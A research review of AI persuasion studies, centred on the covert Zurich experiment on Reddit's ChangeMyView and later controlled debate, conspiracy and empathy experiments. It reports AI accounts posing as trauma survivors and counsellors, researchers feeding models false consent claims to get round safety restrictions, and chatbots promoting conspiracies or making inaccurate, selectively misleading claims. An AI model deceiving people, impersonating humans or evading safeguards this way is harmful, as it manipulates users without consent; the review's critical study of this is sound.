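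The human baseline is a bigger problem because nobody randomly assigned people to write replies to the same posts under the same conditions. The baseline covers direct replies to posts and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the exchange that followed. The people who wrote these replies chose which posts to answer, when to answer them and how much effort to make, and some quickly typed a sentence on a phone. The AI system wrote 16 full replies every time, posted the best one early and skipped posts that required recent knowledge.

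Human members also compete with one another for deltas. If 30 people answer a post and the poster awards one delta, the average persuasive rate under that post is about 3%, however good the replies are. A quick, polished comment can win the delta for an argument that several others were about to make. The comparison with experts partly accounts for differences in skill and effort, but experts also choose where and when to comment. The ratio of six compares the AI system with ordinary activity on the forum, so it does not mean that an AI argument is six times as persuasive as a human argument written with equal care.

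It is also unclear what a delta represents. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives an example in which a poster proposes higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. A reply warns of resentment between departments and of the message unequal pay would send to pupils. The poster thanks the writer for raising factors they had ignored and awards a delta, but doesn't say they have abandoned the proposal. The delta is a real concession, but it is also a public thank-you in a community whose members value open-mindedness. The team did not measure posters' views privately or follow up with them later.

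In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. The users had not asked for counter-arguments, and their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations.

In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, Alpert and Adams (2025) raise the possibility that some of the posters were bots, in which case language models were persuading other language models. Forum members made the same objection, and the team could not rule out the possibility. But bots could explain the gap between AI and human comments only if they were common among the posters and favored AI-written replies over human ones.

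The researchers report that no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, and they take this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because members may normally hesitate to make such accusations in public. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3. Reddit's automated filters also caught many of the accounts.

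### Reconciling the counts

Published figures for the size of the experiment vary. The draft gives 1,061 posts, while 404 Media reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The moderators cite about 1,700 comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed's archive contains 1,532 across 1,515 discussions.

Most of these numbers measure different things. The researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, so later comments probably explain part of the gap between 1,061 and 1,783. Shadow-banned accounts, which can still post but whose posts are hidden from other users, may explain more of it. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. The archive covers 33 accounts and may be incomplete, since many comments disappeared from Reddit after the experiment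 became public.

The result depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, less than half the Generic rate. The larger total presumably includes comments on posts that the posters later deleted and comments that no poster could see, neither of which had a fair chance of a delta. The delta count looks sound, because 137 deltas across the 13 surviving accounts average about 10.5 each, and Jaidka and Ahmed give publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 per account.

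### Objections to the experiment

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished the experiment. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, waited for a reply and told the community about the experiment on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission if asked.

Their central objection was that the researchers had manipulated people who had not agreed to take part. They also objected to the false identities and the profiling of posters from their comment histories. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI content, and the CMV Mod Team describe the forum as "a decidedly human space". One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he had joined it to escape hostility on other social media and that the experiment left him feeling violated. He still thought that the researchers meant well and were right that the problem was serious.

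The moderators also complained that the team had changed its method without going back to the ethics committee. The team had originally planned to use arguments based on values, but replaced these with personalized and fine-tuned ones. It also gave the models false assurances about users' consent, which Alpert and Adams describe as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

Two researchers who study online communities were equally critical in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University said it harmed the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. That harm extends to members who never received an AI reply, and debriefing only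 the posters who did would not repair it.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts.

### The researchers' defence

The team apologized for the disruption but defended going ahead. It argued mainly that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants in artificial settings, whereas a malicious operator would not announce an AI campaign. The researchers considered the question important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They added that ChangeMyView users explicitly ask for opposing arguments, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000 daily.

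The moderators replied that the experiment was unnecessary. They pointed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had used a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView discussions and recruited testers to evaluate replies. That approach avoids deceiving the community, but it doesn't answer the same question, because testers, like Dönmez and Falenska's crowdworkers, can only judge how persuasive a reply seems. The researchers were right that they needed the posters' own reactions, but that doesn't mean they also had to hide the experiment from the moderators as well as the posters.

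Their claim to have protected users is harder to defend. They said that a person had reviewed every comment for harm, and argued that this made it misleading to call the accounts bots. Yet The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The comment by the supposed survivor of statutory rape also passed review, although it described that experience as different from violent rape and real survivors might have been reading the discussion.

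In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without prior consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the expected knowledge outweighs the drawbacks. They must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would from a school's administration before working with its pupils.

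By these standards, there was a reasonable case for the experiment's method and for the value of the knowledge it sought. It did not meet the standard for permission, and Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made it more than low-risk. She admits she might not have foreseen the false identities if she had been on the ethics committee. A committee reviewing this kind of study has to consider what a language model may produce as well as what the researchers plan.

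### The university's response

The researchers stated in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. In Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a university spokesperson says the committee reviewed it in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. The committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not binding at the university, and the team did not comply fully with the rules.

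The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. It also said that the committee had no legal power to prevent publication. The moderators argued that publication would reward the team and encourage others to experiment on communities without asking. After the public reaction, the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. It promised an investigation, stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

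The decision kept the study out of journals, but Retraction Watch preserved a copy of the draft after the researchers withdrew public access, and other researchers cite its figures. Without the full paper, readers cannot examine the deleted posts, the numbers in each arm or the deltas for individual comments. These details would settle some of the doubts about the results.

### Changes at Reddit and in later research

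In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced tighter checks to distinguish people from bots (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). From 31 March 2026, the company extended its "App" labels to the profiles of automated accounts (Help Net Security, 2026, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). It also planned ways for users to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

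These measures would not necessarily stop a similar experiment. A check can confirm that a person is behind an account, but not who or what wrote the comments. The Zurich researchers said that a person reviewed and posted each AI-written reply, and that person could pass the check. The check also would not expose a false claim to be a counsellor or a veteran, which people could make on Reddit long before language models.

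The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) warned that technology companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting outside researchers while continuing to experiment on their own users. The coalition called on review boards and journals to be more vigilant, and on regulators and companies to make all digital experiments on the public more transparent.

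Experiments on Reddit without prior consent have continued to appear. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts, some posing as human, that gave awards to users. The researchers did not ask for consent and planned to disclose the experiment in a public Reddit post when they published the study. The deception was much milder than in the Zurich experiment because the accounts did not argue with anyone or invent traumatic experiences.

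*Outer Limits* (2026) offers a way to keep such deception away from the community. Participants use the real Reddit interface but see posts and comments that the researchers invented, and the software intercepts specified actions, such as replies, before they reach the site. Researchers control the exact wording, so they could show the same argument with and without a claimed identity. Participants still believe the content is real, so the developers obtained ethical review and debriefed everyone afterwards.

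## Controlled debates: how far chatbots move people's views

The Zurich team compared its AI system with forum members who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and it measured success in public deltas. Debate-style studies avoid both problems. Each participant exchanges arguments with a partner who defends an assigned side, and privately rates a statement before and after. Researchers randomly assign a chatbot or a person as the partner, so neither can pick an easy audience. The stronger designs also have a control group that talks about something unrelated. These studies are somewhat less realistic, because researchers pay the participants, which gives them a reason to keep reading that forum users don't have.

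### Early experiments with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side to argue. Their opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

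People who debated GPT-4 with this personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that in a comparison of one debate of each kind, setting ties aside, GPT-4 with the data is the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). GPT-4 without the data (21.9% higher odds) and humans with it (15.7% lower odds) did not differ reliably from humans without it.

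The experiment shows that personalized GPT-4 beat human opponents, but not whether personalization was the reason. Answering that requires comparing GPT-4 with the personal data and GPT-4 without it. The 2025 article reported that difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced the result to a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, had attributed GPT-4's advantage to the personal data.

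The experiment also hindered GPT-4 by instructing it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Later studies set no length limit for chatbots.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a harder case, belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,190 participants each explained to GPT-4 Turbo why they believed a particular one, and the chatbot argued against it over several rounds. Belief fell by about 20% (a rating of 80 would drop to 64), and the effect was still there two months later. According to the description of the study's data, the effect appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracies also fell.

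Psychologists had often argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs are important to their identity, which would mean that facts do little to change their minds. Thomas Costello, the lead author, told Neuroscience News that the result had surprised him until he read the conversations, in which the chatbot gave detailed, page-long rebuttals in every round. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Detailed, accurate rebuttals were a plausible explanation for the effect, but to test this, researchers had to vary how the chatbot argued.

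### Comparing the sources of persuasiveness

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a far larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, in conversations designed to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

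Chatting with a model changed people's views more than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written. The chat moved them 2.94 points (41%) further with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) further with GPT-4.5. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The table shows how much further people moved when the researchers changed one feature of the chatbot.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
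|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are presumably about the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them must come from post-training, the training developers give a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The reward model is a second AI system, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The Zurich system also chose among candidate replies,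 but without measured changes of opinion to train on.

Using a reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase seems to be the source of the figure in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) of a gain of up to 51% from training for persuasion.

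Personal data had the smallest effect. The researchers tried adding people's initial ratings and written reasons to the chatbot's instructions, training models on personalized conversations, and giving the reward model demographic and political details. No method added more than one point. This finding, the corrected result from Salvi and colleagues, and the tiny gain from profiling on ChangeMyView make personalization look much less powerful than many people feared. As on ChangeMyView, the chatbots could already respond to the reasons people gave.

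The researchers also gave the chatbot one of eight sets of instructions at random. The basic version told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version.

To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among the developers' finished models.

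This strongly supports the view that chatbots persuade through content, but the researchers randomized the chatbot's instructions rather than the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence can also make replies longer, better organized or more confident. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the eight strategies was 0.76, but the interval around it ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

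### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A 2023 meta-analysis found that early AI systems were, on average, about as persuasive as humans. Many later experiments compared AI with online workers who had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, given the fact-based instruction that had worked best in 2025. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

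The researchers found their best amateurs through a four-round tournament of 1,154 people. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

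In the table, the human effect is the shift in opinion compared with the control group, and the last column shows how much further the AI moved people. The coached debaters are compared with the AI in the same experiment, and the other groups with the AI's pooled result from the first three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
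|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About three hours of earlier rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

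The coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so selection and training clearly help, but none of them matched the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and the best individual reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among initial opponents of the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI came to support it, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

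The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to behaviour, though giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision.

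The setting favoured the AI in some ways. All conversations took place in text, between strangers. To keep people from using AI themselves, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could insert prepared material, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Canvassers who normally rely on their voice and presence could not use them. The results are weak evidence of how the same people would do in person, or how an AI would compare with a friend.

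The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but the decline is large enough to leave little doubt that the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off.

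### Speed, length and the number of claims

The coaching and a deliberately slowed AI provide the best evidence on why the AI won. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

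The researchers then limited an AI to roughly the message length and writing time of human debaters. The elite debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same kind of AI without the limits.

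Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half exchanges, but the unconstrained AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in each and the constrained one about 350. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned were each about 12 points lower with the constrained AI on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment were six to seven points lower. People rated the constrained AI as more human-like, but it persuaded them less.

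These results suggest that persuasiveness depends on the quantity of information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered. A fast, long reply gives readers more facts and may also leave them less opportunity to think of objections.

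The tie is also hard to explain by the number of claims. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that they went from about three to about four and a half. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing stronger points or phrasing them better. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI, although the interval just included zero. The number of claims still explains the unconstrained AI's lead better than any other factor the researchers examined.

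It is also uncertain how the facts persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the effect, that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular reader, or that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, people would be responding to the number of arguments rather than their content.

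### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive chatbots tended to be the least accurate, which suggests that people weren't responding only to good evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

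The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims, and there is little evidence that falsehood itself persuades. When the researchers told a version of Llama to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

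Readers' reactions, however, do little to discourage false claims. In the 2026 study, people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had nearly the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The experiments had no comparison group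 without a persuasive conversation, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else.

Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. This may be because the other chatbot had to challenge an idea they found partly credible.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Part of the remaining effect came from misleading people by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

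Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote a conspiracy and lowered belief by 14.0 points instead. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in most cases and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions.

Two findings are more encouraging. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief in the conspiracy below its original level. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, and conversations that debunked a conspiracy changed what they were willing to share much more than conversations that promoted it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

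### Smaller studies and chatbots without a side

Some experiments found no advantage for AI. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people considered five questions of Israeli policy in Hebrew. They either chatted on Telegram or read short paragraphs, and they knew whether their partner was a person or a bot. After chatting, they changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers with a GPT-4 bot and 23.6% with a human. After reading, they changed 18.4% with the bot and 21.2% with a human.

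The researchers conclude that people and AI were similarly persuasive, and that conversation was no more persuasive than text. With 50 people in each condition, the study could not have detected most of the differences that the British experiments found. The 99.9% interval around 19.2% runs from 0.8% to 37.5%. The task also differed, because partners discussed five topics in one conversation and the human partners had no instructions to persuade anyone. A second model shortened the bot's messages and matched them to the user's style, which would have removed much of the detail that seems to help chatbots.

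There was also no group that simply answered the questions twice, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) shows why this matters. In this experiment with 83 people, 59% shifted their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that took their side. Opposition may well have had an effect, but many people's opinions shifted without it.

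Most of the large effects come from chatbots told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested chatbots without that instruction. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or to chat about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where the chatbot argues for a side.

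The shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly healthy. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations with AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Talking to a well-informed chatbot may give people the information they would get from deliberation, but not the experience of meeting fellow citizens who disagree with them.

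### Arguing for or against one's own view

Participants in a debate can also be persuaded by their own arguments. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants in every condition except personalized GPT-4 tended to move towards the side they had argued, despite their opponent's arguments. An opponent in this kind of study therefore has to overcome both the participant's original opinion and the effect of arguing for a side.

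In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view. Most debated a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Research on classroom debates suggested that arguing against their own view would open people's minds more, because people tend to be persuaded by reasons they come up with themselves.

With a chatbot, by contrast, people who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who played devil's advocate. Their preference for people who shared their view over people who disagreed also fell by 0.21 standard deviations more. This makes sense if the chatbot's arguments are the main reason people's views change, because people who defend their own view hear the chatbot argue against it, while those who play devil's advocate hear it defend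 what they already believe.

Debating the chatbot from one's own side also shifted people's positions more than writing an essay did (0.43 standard deviations). It did not clearly reduce dislike of the other side, and support for democratic norms fell slightly compared with the essay groups. These comparisons are less certain because the essay groups were very small.

Playing devil's advocate may have had one delayed benefit. In the two weeks after the first session, people who had argued against their own view to the chatbot became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they treat the result as an idea for further research.

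### People who resist

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that average effects hide the people who matter most. They read the published transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy experiment and found that resistance was a central feature of the conversations with the participants most invested in their theory. Some called the chatbot naive for trusting official sources. Others became angry, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

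The later experiments support part of this objection. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracies, belief fell by 12.1 points on average, and 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points. Those participants contributed at least 6.4 points of the average (0.16 × 40), so about one person in six accounted for more than half of the effect, and many of the others must have moved very little.

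This is consistent with the finding that the 2024 chatbot worked even for people with entrenched beliefs, because a group can shift on average while many of its members refuse to change their minds. Wardle and colleagues also raise the possibility that some resisters left with stronger beliefs than before, but angry messages in a transcript are not evidence of that. Showing it would require comparing the resisters with similar people who had not talked to the chatbot.

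People form a picture of who is speaking, even when the speaker is a chatbot that belongs to no group. Some participants argued that liberals program all AI chatbots. To them, the chatbot was something like a member of an out-group, and they had already discounted it as a source of evidence.

### Shared groups and empathy in the debates

These experiments show that a chatbot can persuade people strongly without sharing a group with them. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues recognized it as an AI, and it still did at least as well as human opponents. However, none of the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a group it shared with the participant, so a shared identity might still add to the effect.

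The evidence on empathy is more mixed. In the 2025 study, which compared eight strategies, a chatbot given instructions based on deep canvassing was less persuasive than one simply told to be as persuasive as it could. In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 study, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or attentive listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, humans expressed more support, trust and similarity than GPT-4 and told more stories, but gained no advantage from doing so.

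But none of these comparisons held the arguments constant. A chatbot that spends its turns asking about someone's experiences has less room for facts, so the deep-canvassing instructions may have failed for lack of content rather than because of their warmth. The successful chatbots also showed some warmth. Wardle and colleagues note that the 2024 chatbot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and reflected it back to them, although its instructions did not mention this. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Feeling understood may have led them to give more, or the AI may have seemed more empathetic because it answered them so fully.

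Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a chatbot's manner by randomly assigning it to either an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion. The collaborative style made no significant difference among people who defended their own view. When people argued against their own view, though, the collaborative chatbot narrowed the gap between how they felt about people on their own side and people on the other side more than the adversarial one did.

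## Experiments that vary the chatbot's empathy

Warm and cool chatbots usually say different things, so when a warm chatbot persuades people, its warmth may not be the reason. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating the effect of a chatbot's manner from the effect of what it says. In two experiments with 1,035 American adults, a chatbot argued against each person's most extreme political view, and the researchers randomly varied how it argued.

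Participants first rated their positions on gun regulation, the federal budget deficit, energy policy and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. They then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme. That text opened a conversation with GPT-4o-mini, which participants knew was an AI. They had to send at least six messages.

The blunt version of the chatbot avoided the language of conversational receptiveness and used words that signal a closed mind. The receptive version hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and avoided flatly negating it. The listening version did the same and also practised active listening, mainly by asking questions at the end of each message. A control group had a pleasant chat with the AI about firefighters. The receptive version was dropped after the first experiment because its effects did not differ from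 those of the listening version.

The rules for receptive wording came from research on conversations between people. In that research, people whose opponent was receptive thought better of that opponent and began to write more receptively.

Participants noticed the chatbot's manner. They rated the listening version 3.5 standard deviations higher than the blunt one for how well it listened, a very large difference. If manner has much effect on persuasion, these experiments had a good chance of detecting it.

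The table gives the combined results of both experiments in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the listening version.

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt version |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 | No reliable difference |
| Better opinion of the character of people who disagree | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
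| Willingness to talk with a person who disagrees | Not compared | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk with the same chatbot again | Not compared | 1.35 |

### Change of view

The blunt and listening versions changed people's views about equally. Hruschka and Appel scored each answer from 0 to 5 by its distance from the middle of the scale, and participants started at about 4.1 on average. Compared with the firefighter group, people moved 0.28 standard deviations closer to the middle after talking with the blunt version and 0.27 after talking with the listening version, roughly 0.3 points in both cases. This comparison matters because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, which might have softened anyway.

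The 95% interval for the difference between the two versions is within 0.20 standard deviations of zero in either direction. That rules out a large benefit from empathy, but not one as small as the 0.08 that human canvassers achieved. The chatbot also wrote its own arguments in each version, so their quality may have differed. In the first experiment alone, views did not differ reliably among the four groups, so the evidence that arguing changed views at all depends on combining the two experiments.

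An older experiment, *Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science* (Wang and Tanes-Ehle, 2022), kept the content more constant. It used scripted chatbots from before ChatGPT. Its 189 participants believed, or were unsure about, at least one of two conspiracy theories: that someone had engineered the COVID-19 virus and released it on purpose, and that climate scientists manipulate their data for money and prestige. Participants read an article against the theory or received equivalent information from a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot also expressed understanding of their confusion and told them that many people shared that confusion.

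On a seven-point scale, belief in the COVID-19 theory fell by 0.52 points after the article, 0.18 after the more empathetic chatbot and 0.03 after the less empathetic one. Belief in the climate theory fell by 0.16, 0.43 and 0.29 points, respectively. On both topics, the more empathetic chatbot reduced belief by about 0.15 points more than the less empathetic one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each chatbot group had only 30 to 38 people. The published standard errors suggest that the true difference for the COVID-19 theory could be anywhere from about 0.2 points in favor of the less empathetic chatbot to about 0.5 points in favor of the more empathetic one.

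In Wang and Tanes-Ehle's climate change experiment, the empathetic chatbot beat the article among people who were comfortable with ambiguity. The researchers had suspected that an empathetic conversation might come across as openness to negotiation, which would unsettle people who want a definite answer. But only 88 people took part, so the result needs repeating. The chatbot was also scripted and, unlike newer chatbots, could not properly answer a participant's objections.

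Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied a chatbot's personality and measured a decision instead of an opinion. In the study, 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom each talked for three minutes with GPT-4o, which asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. Its messages were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight personalities. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

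Donations did not differ reliably between the chatbot's eight personalities, or between emotional and rational appeals. People who felt more empathy for the charity's cause gave more, by €1.89 for each point on the rating scale. The chatbot's personality had no reliable effect on this empathy, which was what participants felt for the cause, not empathy the chatbot expressed toward them.

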